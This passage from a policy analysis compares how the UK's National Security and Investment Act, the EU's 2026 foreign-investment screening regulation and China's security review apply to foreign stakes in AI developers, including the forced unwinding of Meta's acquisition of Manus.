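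The call-in power covers every sector, and it covers foreign companies that supply goods or services to people in the UK. In principle, British ministers could therefore review an Emirati fund's stake in Anthropic, which has British customers, if the stake gave the fund material influence. This would be hard because officials can demand information from a foreign buyer of a foreign company's shares only if the buyer has its own link to the UK, such as doing business there.

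The material influence test is better suited than anything in US investment law to an investor who provides money but has no formal control. Officials can find material influence even if the investor has no board seat or right to technical information. They can also consider an investor's interests together, so a small shareholding and a contract to supply the developer's data centre might be enough in combination.

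However, the influence must result from acquiring "a right or interest" in the company or in relation to it. A developer's hope that a fund will join its next funding round gives the fund no such right. If a state fund holds a passive 3% of a developer that badly wants more of its money, ministers would struggle to show that the fund's influence came from its shares. The Act would narrow the gap that American law leaves for passive investors, but probably wouldn't close it.

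Ministers can call in a deal within six months of learning about it, and usually no more than five years after the deal itself. The five-year limit doesn't apply if the buyer broke the duty to notify. Ministers can call in each deal only once, so, like CFIUS, they can't reopen a cleared deal even if the developer's models later become more powerful. They can reconsider if the buyer gave them false information that affected the decision.

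Buying more shares does not count as gaining material influence if the investor already has it. A fund that already has material influence at 10% could therefore raise its stake to 25% without giving ministers a new reason to call in the deal, as long as it still couldn't pass or block a resolution. The American rule on covered investments has a similar weakness.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 does not cover deals completed before November 12, 2020. Google bought DeepMind, the best-known British AI developer, in 2014, so ministers cannot use the Act to review that purchase.

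### Whether model weights count as an asset

Ministers can also call in purchases of assets, including land, equipment and "ideas, information or techniques which have industrial, commercial or other economic value". The examples in the NSI Act include trade secrets, databases, source code, algorithms and software. Model weights are not listed, but the list is only illustrative, and weights are information with commercial value. They should qualify if someone uses them in connection with work in the UK or to serve customers there.

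A person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right or interest that lets them use it, use it more than before, or direct how others use it. The seller does not have to give the asset up. If a British developer licensed a copy of its weights to a foreign company, ministers could call in the licence even if the developer kept the original and the company bought no shares.

Training methods probably qualify too, since they are techniques with economic value. A shareholder whose contract entitles it to learn and use a developer's methods would acquire a right of the kind the Act describes. It is less clear whether the Act applies when a director informally tells a shareholder about a method, because the shareholder acquires no right to it. Like the rest of investment law, this part of the Act does not protect against theft, since a hacker who copies the weights acquires no right to them.

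Read literally, the definition covers a company that pays to use a model over the internet, because the company has acquired a right that lets it use the model, and the exception for private individuals doesn't apply to companies. Ministers won't review ordinary chatbot subscriptions, and they would need to suspect a security risk first. But they might be able to stop a British developer from renting its model to a foreign weapons maker. The US Commerce Department claimed a similar power over remote access in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, with a much weaker legal basis.

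The government does use its power over assets. The only deal it prohibited in 2025–26 was a Chinese-backed venture's plan to acquire tangible and intangible assets from the British company Versarien, the defence think tank RUSI reports in *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*. The case did not concern AI, but it shows officials will treat the transfer of know-how as seriously as the sale of a company.

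No one has to notify the government of an asset purchase, so officials may not hear of a licence until the recipient has the weights. Ministers could change this without a new Act, because the existing one lets them require notification of some asset purchases by regulation. A rule covering transfers of weights from the most capable models seems worth having, because few developers make such transfers and officials can't recover a copied file by reviewing the transfer afterwards. The rule would need an exception for published weights, which anyone can download.

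### Which AI companies are on the list

The current definition of the AI sector dates from 2021 and says nothing about how powerful a model is. Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* regulations (2021), AI is technology for programming or training a device or software to do three things in pursuit of an objective: perceive its environment through data, interpret data in a way that approximates human-like abilities such as reasoning, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions. A company falls within the sector if it researches AI, or develops or produces things that use AI, for at least one of these purposes:

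- identifying or tracking objects, people or events;
- advanced robotics;
- cyber security.

The developer must also do this work in the UK. A London laboratory that sells a tool for finding software flaws qualifies, but one that trains an equally capable general-purpose model may not if it doesn't develop the model for any of the three purposes. *National Security Regime*, by the law firm Bristows, says companies find the test hard because they have to consider what their AI could do as well as how they use it. If the test is read cautiously, to include what a model could do, nearly every frontier developer would qualify, since a strong general model can help with cyber security.

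The same wording also covers some companies that make medical AI. The BVCA, the trade body for British private equity and venture capital, told the government that its members had to notify deals involving AI that reads heart scans, examines images of bone marrow or detects sepsis (BVCA, 2025). Officials rejected notifications for AI that monitors dementia and Parkinson's disease as outside the rules. The BVCA wants fewer notifications and chose its examples accordingly, but they suggest that the definition is a poor guide to national security risk.

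### The planned new definition

In July 2025 the government proposed dropping companies that only use off-the-shelf AI as an internal tool. It also proposed adding companies whose development work creates or improves AI capabilities, speeds up computation, or produces technology unavailable to consumers. A frontier laboratory would clearly qualify by improving AI capabilities, whatever the model's intended purpose.

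The UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), its response to the consultation, summarizes 25 submissions on AI. Most of them broadly welcomed the proposal, but some respondents thought it would still cover routine business activities. They suggested several ways to narrow it:

- set a threshold for the computing power used;
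- exclude companies that license another firm's AI and do not develop it further;
- ignore minor technical changes to an AI system;
- limit the rules on testing to sensitive work, such as safety and security tests of frontier models.

The British Private Equity and Venture Capital Association (BVCA) was among those who wanted a computing threshold. It proposed 10^25 operations for training a model, or 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Models designed for military, intelligence or mass surveillance uses, or intended for uses such as cyber security and robot control, would be covered however much computing was used to train them. The BVCA attributed this approach to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), but the rules it cited govern American investment abroad.

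A threshold of this kind is attractive because a developer can count operations much more easily than it can decide whether its software approximates reasoning. The BVCA's figure is a tenth of the one in the abandoned US export control, so it would cover many more models. But it would go out of date in the same way, as developers find more efficient training methods.

In its response of March 12, 2026, the government promised to limit the main part of the definition to companies that create or modify AI systems themselves, which would leave out most companies that only use them. It also promised to exclude licensed third-party systems, routine business use, and some of the changes companies make and tests they run when they install AI. It did not adopt a computing threshold.

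The government said it would also reconsider which kinds of testing to cover. A company that tests frontier models for weaknesses may know how to get around their safeguards, so a foreign state could learn a lot by buying the tester, even if the developer were well protected.

The new definition should describe frontier developers much better than the 2021 text does. However, the UK Government's *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*, a press release issued the day the definition was announced, said that officials were still working on the exact wording. It said the government would put the necessary secondary legislation before Parliament later in 2026 and that the old rules would apply until then.

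In July, shortly before a change of prime minister, Mitchell and colleagues described the planned changes as on hold. On September 28, RUSI still described them as subject to secondary legislation. Investors at that date therefore had to apply the 2021 definition, even to companies whose models its drafters probably did not foresee.

### A 10% stake with a board seat

A foreign fund that paid £200 million for 10% of a British AI developer and appointed one of its seven directors would not have to notify the government. A 10% stake is below the lowest threshold and, in an ordinary company, does not carry enough votes to block a resolution. The fund would not have to notify even if the developer clearly met both the old and new definitions of the AI sector.

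Ministers can call in the deal if they suspect a security risk and the fund gains material influence, even if it doesn't use that influence. The fund's director may have little influence if the founder holds 60% of the votes and chooses the other six directors. The case for material influence is strong if no other shareholder holds more than 5% and the other directors rely on the fund's appointee for advice about AI.

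The fund could remove the uncertainty by submitting a voluntary notice. In 2025–26 officials took an average of 13 working days to accept one, and then had 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in. The fund could therefore wait almost nine weeks for the first decision.

The result changes if the fund later acquires more:

| What the fund acquires | Must it notify? | Can ministers call in the deal? |
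| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% with a board seat | No | Yes, if this brings material influence |
| A licence to run the developer's weights | No | Yes, as an asset purchase |
| Another 12%, when it already has material influence | No | No, unless it can now pass or block a resolution |
| A further 8%, taking it to 30% | Yes, if the developer is in a listed sector | Yes |

In the United States, the board seat alone would bring most foreign funds' stakes under review if the developer were a TID US business. British ministers, by contrast, must show that the investor has material influence over the company, but they can act regardless of what the company makes.

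### What officials did in 2025–26

The government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026: 1,135 compulsory notices, 147 voluntary ones and 42 requests to validate completed deals, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Officials reviewed 1,220 notified deals and called in 54. Bristows' *NSIA report no 5* says they also called in six deals that nobody had notified, after monitoring the market.

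Most of the deals that officials called in went ahead without conditions. The government issued 44 final clearances and nine final orders, down from 17 orders the previous year. A final order imposes conditions on a deal or stops it. The government has blocked or unwound only seven deals in four years.

AI was the fifth most frequently called-in sector in 2024–25, according to Mondaq's *Developing trends from the latest annual report*. In 2025–26, it was not among the leading sectors for notifications or final orders. Defence accounted for 58% of notifications, while five of the nine orders concerned advanced materials and three data infrastructure. AI may have ranked low partly because, under the 2021 definition, a company outside the listed purposes doesn't have to notify.

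The public can see the most serious cases because the government must announce every final order (UK Government, *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021*, 2022), though it need not publish anything about a deal before then. If it attached conditions to a foreign stake in an AI developer, the public would learn that an order existed. In the United States, CFIUS keeps even the existence of a mitigation agreement secret.

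Although the law applies to buyers of every nationality, officials treat them very differently:

| Buyer's country | Share of accepted notifications | Share of call-ins | Final orders, out of nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 72% | 52% | 5 |
| United States | 28% | 23% | 2 |
| China | 2% | 30% | 3 |

The columns add up to more than the total because some deals involve buyers from more than one country. By a rough calculation, officials called in about 3% of notified deals with a British buyer, and probably more than half of those with a Chinese one. British buyers still received the most orders, which suggests that officials consider what the target company does as well as who is buying it. In 2025, for example, they required the buyer of Oxford Nanoscience to keep manufacturing in the UK and supplying from there. They could impose a similar condition to keep an AI developer's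 research in the country.

These figures are the best evidence of the burden a compulsory threshold creates. The UK made final orders on fewer than 1% of the deals it reviewed, while CFIUS, which relies mostly on voluntary filing, adopted conditions or other measures in about 7% of its 2025 filings. The British rule brings in many harmless deals, and their volume slows the system. Officials took an average of 11 working days to accept a compulsory notice, up from seven the year before. They also found 42 possible offences of closing a deal without approval, but asked for reassurances instead of imposing penalties.

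The UK would do better to keep the 25% threshold for most companies and require notice of any board seat or technical access at those that train the most capable models. Lowering the threshold to 10% in every listed sector would be a mistake. The NSI Act already lets ministers change by regulation which purchases buyers must notify, and the extra work should be small because the UK has few developers of the most capable models.

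Investors would object to the delay, and for start-ups the objection is reasonable. BVCA warns that a young company waiting for venture capital can struggle, or even collapse, while officials consider a deal. A rule limited to the most capable models would exempt most start-ups. It would also miss a new laboratory that had a valuable training method but had not yet built a large model. A foreign fund could buy 10% of that laboratory for a tiny fraction of the price of the same stake in a frontier developer.

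## How the European Union and China screen AI investments

Regulation (EU) 2026/1386 requires every EU country to screen foreign investments in a common list of sectors. It defines those investments by the influence they give the investor, not by a percentage stake. From January 2028, a foreign fund that wants 10% of a leading European AI developer and a seat on its board may therefore need a government's approval before buying. In the UK, the same fund can complete the purchase without notifying anyone, though ministers might call it in for review later.

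China explains its decisions much less than the European Union does. In 2026 it ordered Meta to give up an AI company that Meta had already bought. The case is the best test so far of whether a government can reverse such a purchase.

### What every EU country must screen

National governments, not the EU itself, approve or block foreign investments in Europe. Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI screening regulation* reports that 26 of the 27 member states had screening laws before the new Regulation, with Cyprus due to follow in April 2026. The Regulation's requirement that every member state have one therefore changes little, and its common list of sectors matters more.

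The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation on the screening of foreign investments in the Union* (2026) requires each EU country to make foreign investments subject to advance approval when the target company works in certain fields, including AI, semiconductors, quantum technology, military goods, voting systems and critical infrastructure. Countries can add other sectors. Some preparatory provisions have applied since July 16, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *New EU Regulation on the screening of foreign investments* (2026). The Regulation takes full effect on January 17, 2028, according to Paul Weiss' *The new EU FDI screening regulation*.

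It won't apply to deals that close by the 2028 date. A fund that wants to buy a European developer has some reason to do so before then, but it must still follow the national law of the country concerned.

Two kinds of AI are on the list:

- general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category from the EU's AI Act, and AI systems based on them;
- general-purpose models, or systems based on them, that are suitable for developing space or defence applications.

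As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, the same figure the BVCA proposed for the UK. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate an equally capable model that was trained with less computation, so the category should go out of date more slowly than a fixed limit would.

The list covers "any technology or know-how" specifically related to such AI, provided the company researches or develops it. A laboratory with a method for training frontier models might therefore be covered before it has trained one. This is an advantage over US law, which protects training methods from investors only if the model is a critical technology.

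The definition could also cover far too many companies. A start-up that builds a customer-service tool on someone else's frontier model is developing an AI system based on that model, so the Regulation, read literally, would require a foreign investor to get approval before taking an influential stake in the start-up. British respondents raised a similar problem with their own government's proposal. National officials may read the EU text more narrowly, but it contains no exception for such companies.

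### Influence short of control

A foreign investment falls under the Regulation if it aims at "lasting and direct links" with the company and enables the investor to participate effectively in its management or control. According to the preamble, the ability to materially affect the company's commercial policy, behaviour or decisions may count as effective participation. The preamble lists shareholdings, votes, significant board representation and contracts as possible sources of this influence, "including leverage resulting from supplier relationships".

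Under that last phrase, if a state fund bought 5% of an AI developer whose data centre belonged to the fund's sister company, a European government could reasonably consider the lease as well as the shares. CFIUS would find this harder. But a preamble only guides how a law is interpreted, and the binding definition doesn't mention suppliers.

The Regulation's preamble excludes purely financial investments made without any intention to influence the company. The Regulation therefore doesn't cover a state fund that buys a passive stake, even if the developer is eager for the fund's money in its next funding round.

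The table applies these rules to a foreign state fund and a European developer whose model has systemic risk.

| What the fund does | Does the Regulation require approval first? |
| --- | --- |
| Buys a passive 5% | No |
| Buys 5% and receives technical briefings, but has no say in decisions | Probably not |
| Buys 5% while a sister company supplies most of the developer's computing power | Probably, if this gives the fund real influence |
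| Buys 10% with a board seat | Yes, if the fund can materially affect decisions |
| Buys the whole company through a Dutch subsidiary | Yes |
| Founds a new laboratory in the EU | No, but a country may choose to screen it |

EU screening may miss a fund that receives technical briefings from an AI developer but takes no part in managing it. The EU defines foreign investment by participation in management, whereas American law treats access to certain technical information as a reason for review in itself. European officials must consider an investor's access to sensitive information, but only once they are assessing a deal.

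National thresholds could leave a larger gap. Germany amended its foreign trade rules in 2021 to require a filing when a buyer from outside the EU acquires 20% of the votes in a company whose AI has certain uses, such as automated cyber attacks, impersonating people to spread disinformation, and some kinds of surveillance. A 10% stake with one board seat would normally fall below that threshold, even if the developer's AI had one of the listed uses.

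It is unclear how far Germany would have to change this by 2028. The Regulation requires approval for any investment that enables effective participation in a company in a listed sector, and a 10% stake with a board seat can do so. But the preamble lets countries specify the voting thresholds that trigger screening. If many choose 20% or 25%, investors with small but influential stakes will often escape the approval requirement. The Commission could prevent this by publishing, well before 2028, its view of stakes below the national thresholds.

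### Foreign owners behind European companies

The EU's 2019 regulation covered only investments that foreigners made directly. The new one also covers purchases by an EU company that a foreign investor controls, so a Chinese group can't avoid screening by buying a Spanish AI laboratory through its Luxembourg subsidiary.

This helps less when the foreign money comes through a fund. If a European manager makes every decision and a foreign state is only a limited partner, the state probably doesn't control the fund, and the fund counts as an ordinary EU investor. The United States has the same difficulty. Officials who review a deal must consider whether the investor's ownership structure is opaque, and they can demand information from anyone in its chain of control.

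Most of the leading developers are American, but the Regulation protects companies established in the EU. A French or Irish subsidiary that does research for an American developer could qualify. The preamble suggests that the Regulation would also apply if a new owner took control further up the subsidiary's ownership chain, but it doesn't discuss a minority stake in a foreign parent. European officials would probably not intervene if a Gulf fund bought 4% of Anthropic.

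The Regulation also has no equivalent of the American list of excepted countries, because its screening rules may not discriminate between countries outside the EU. A Canadian fund will have to file on the same terms as a Chinese one. Officials can still treat the two differently when they assess risk. For instance, they must consider whether an investor's home country can force it to share information with intelligence services without due process or oversight.

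### Advice that a government can reject

Suppose an Emirati state fund wants an influential stake in a French developer of frontier models. Because a foreign government controls the fund, France would have to notify the other member states and the Commission within 15 days of the filing. The other member states would normally have 20 days from that notice to comment, and the Commission 30 days to issue an opinion. Requests for more information would extend these deadlines.

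France would have to take the replies into account, hold a meeting if asked, and explain any disagreement. It could then approve the deal anyway, even though the harm could spread well beyond France. If the fund passed a frontier model's weights to a hostile government, German and Polish companies would face the resulting cyber attacks too. But the EU treaties leave national security to each country, and member states would have found it very hard to agree on a binding EU veto.

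The Commission can also advise all member states about several investments that together create a risk, including completed ones. For example, a state fund might take modest stakes in three competing developers. Each stake would be harmless by itself, but the fund could learn a lot by comparing the developers. American review considers one transaction at a time, so this seems a useful addition even though the advice isn't binding.

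A government that finds a risk can change the investor's voting rights, restrict its access to sensitive technology or require cybersecurity measures. It may prohibit the deal only if nothing else would deal with the risk adequately. The parties can challenge the decision in court.

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union chose advance approval because later review may come too late for some investments, which could bring "irreversible access to sensitive information, critical technologies, essential infrastructure or strategic assets". If an investor fails to file, the government must be able to review the deal for at least two years after it closes.

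In a joint statement published with the European Parliament's *Screening of foreign investments in the Union* (2026), the Commission said it also intended to set targeted conditions for foreign investments in selected strategic sectors. The statement doesn't name AI. It is mainly about competitiveness and Europe's dependence on others, so the conditions may do little to protect model weights.

### China's security review

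China's rules for reviewing foreign investment took effect in January 2021. An office under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, issues the decisions. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, explains that the rules cover investments in key technologies and important information technology when a foreign investor gains "actual control" of the company.

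An investor can consult the office before filing, change its plan during the review, or accept conditions in writing. If the office prohibits a deal that has already closed, the parties must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation before the deal. They can't appeal to a court or within the government.

The Manus case was probably the first publicly reported prohibition in China's AI sector under these rules, according to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026). Manus is a general-purpose AI agent, and its history made it hard to say which country its developer belonged to.

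| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April 2022 | Butterfly Effect starts up in Beijing, where its engineers reportedly build an early version of Manus |
| Around 2023 | The founders' group sets up a Singapore company, also called Butterfly Effect |
| March 2025 | Manus launches |
| Mid-2025 | The headquarters and core team move to Singapore |
| December 29, 2025 | Manus announces that it is joining Meta |
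| January 8, 2026 | China's Commerce Ministry says it will assess the deal |
| April 27, 2026 | The review office prohibits the deal and orders the parties to undo it |
| August 11, 2026 | Manus tells users that it is separating from Meta |

The companies never disclosed a price, but press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The deal had closed about four months before the April order, and Meta had already integrated Manus's operations, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

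### How China reached a Singapore company

Meta, an American company, had bought Manus, a Singaporean one, so China's authority to block the deal wasn't obvious. China's one-line statement cited "laws and regulations" without naming any (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*).

Chinese law covers foreigners who invest in the country "directly or indirectly", and the review office prohibited the acquisition of the Manus "project", not of shares in a particular company. Chambers plausibly suggests that the office may have regarded the early work in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous process. On that view, Meta had indirectly taken control of a technology project that began in China, and moving the company's registration did not exempt the deal from review.

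Investors can't tell from the order how strong a connection to China must be for this theory to apply. A Chinese engineer who starts a company in Singapore from scratch has a much weaker connection than Manus did, but might still be covered.

Before the prohibition, the Commerce Ministry named other laws it would check, including those on technology exports and cross-border data transfers. Chinese officials have not published a finding under any of them. Export law may have been a poor fit because the relevant entry in China's control list covers certain speech and AI interface technologies only if they are designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages. If Manus's technology fell outside the list, ownership review let China act where its export controls could not. In the United States, supporters of export controls usually expect them to reach cases that ownership review cannot.

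China also needed a way to make two foreign companies obey the order. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China, though the Commerce Ministry said it wasn't aware of this. If the report is right, the executives' presence in China probably gave the government more leverage than its legal theory did. A government with no power over a company's people or assets would have found the same order much harder to enforce.

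### What Meta could give back

The parties carried out much of the order. Lee (2026) reports in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June 12. A week later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) described a plan for early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, to buy Manus back for $2 billion. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

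The final terms of the buyback aren't public, but the separation went ahead. On October 8, Manus's parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million and resumed independent operations, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent took part.

This was quick for a forced separation. In August 2020, the United States ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to divest TikTok's American business, but the joint venture that took over the business didn't begin until January 2026, and ByteDance kept just under 20% of the venture.

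Returning the company's knowledge is harder, because Meta and Manus were connected for about five and a half months between the announcement and Lee's report.

| What Meta could have gained | How the parties could reverse it | What is publicly known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares | Sell them | Manus is independent again |
| Access to Manus's systems | Cut the connections | Meta did this by June 12 |
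| User data | Delete it | Manus said it would delete part of the data from the period |
| Copies of code or models | Delete every copy | Nothing |
| Knowledge of how Manus built its agent | No reliable way | Nothing |

There is no public evidence that Meta kept anything it should have returned. Chambers argues that the parties to a merger can almost never fully separate their data, systems and teams afterwards. That seems right, but the article doesn't show that the separation was incomplete in this case. Meta may also have learned little that its own engineers didn't already know.

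Still, Chinese officials would find it very hard to check whether Meta had kept Manus's technology. Meta could show them records of deleted files, but officials can't freely inspect its data centres in the United States, and no inspection would reveal what an engineer remembers. An order to sell shares also doesn't stop the buyer from hiring staff later. Manus had only 105 employees shortly before the sale, so a rival that recruited ten key employees might obtain much of the know-how without buying the company.

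Manus was known for its agent, not for a frontier model of its own, so the case is a better test of whether a government can recover know-how than model weights. Weights would probably be harder to recover, because a buyer that had access for five months could make many copies. At 10 gigabits a second, a common speed inside data centres, two terabytes of weights would take less than half an hour to transfer.

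The case is therefore good evidence for the EU's preference for approval before closing. If Meta had needed China's approval first, it would have learned only what Manus disclosed during the negotiations. But a prior-approval rule works only if the parties know it applies to them, and the managers of a company that has moved to Singapore may honestly believe they no longer need Beijing's approval.

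### American money in Chinese AI developers

China's rule on key technologies applies only when an investor gains actual control, so as written it doesn't cover a passive American stake in a Chinese AI developer. Officials may be blocking such investments less formally. Three days before the Manus order, Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) reported that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private technology firms to reject American capital in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. The report relied on unnamed sources and identified Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, as one of the firms.

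StepFun, another AI developer, received the same guidance, according to Reuters' summary of the report. Regulators had also decided on similar restrictions for ByteDance. Reuters initially wrote that regulators had told ByteDance about the restrictions, but later corrected that statement.

The NDRC denied the story on May 22, when its spokesperson, Li Chao, said that China had never required its technology companies to reject foreign investment (Xinhua, *China never barred tech firms from accepting foreign investment*, 2026). Li added that such investment must comply with Chinese law and not harm national security.

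The denial doesn't quite contradict Bloomberg's report, which described a request to get approval before accepting American money. An agency could make that request and still truthfully deny banning foreign investment. Informal guidance would also leave few documents for outsiders to find. Bloomberg's account seems more likely than not to be right, but no company has publicly confirmed it.

If it is right, China controls passive stakes more tightly than the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU does. A developer would need permission to accept American money even if the investor got no board seat, technical information or voting rights. Officials could then refuse the money before a company came to depend on it, which would close the gap that worries critics of Gulf investment in American developers.

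Requiring permission for each American investor would also be costly. Moonshot was considering a stock-market listing at the time, and a company under such a rule has fewer buyers and probably gets a lower price. Without published criteria, the company can't predict which investors officials will accept. The United States could adopt a similar rule for its largest developers, with clear criteria and a deadline for decisions, but those developers raise far more money from abroad and would have more to lose from a refusal.
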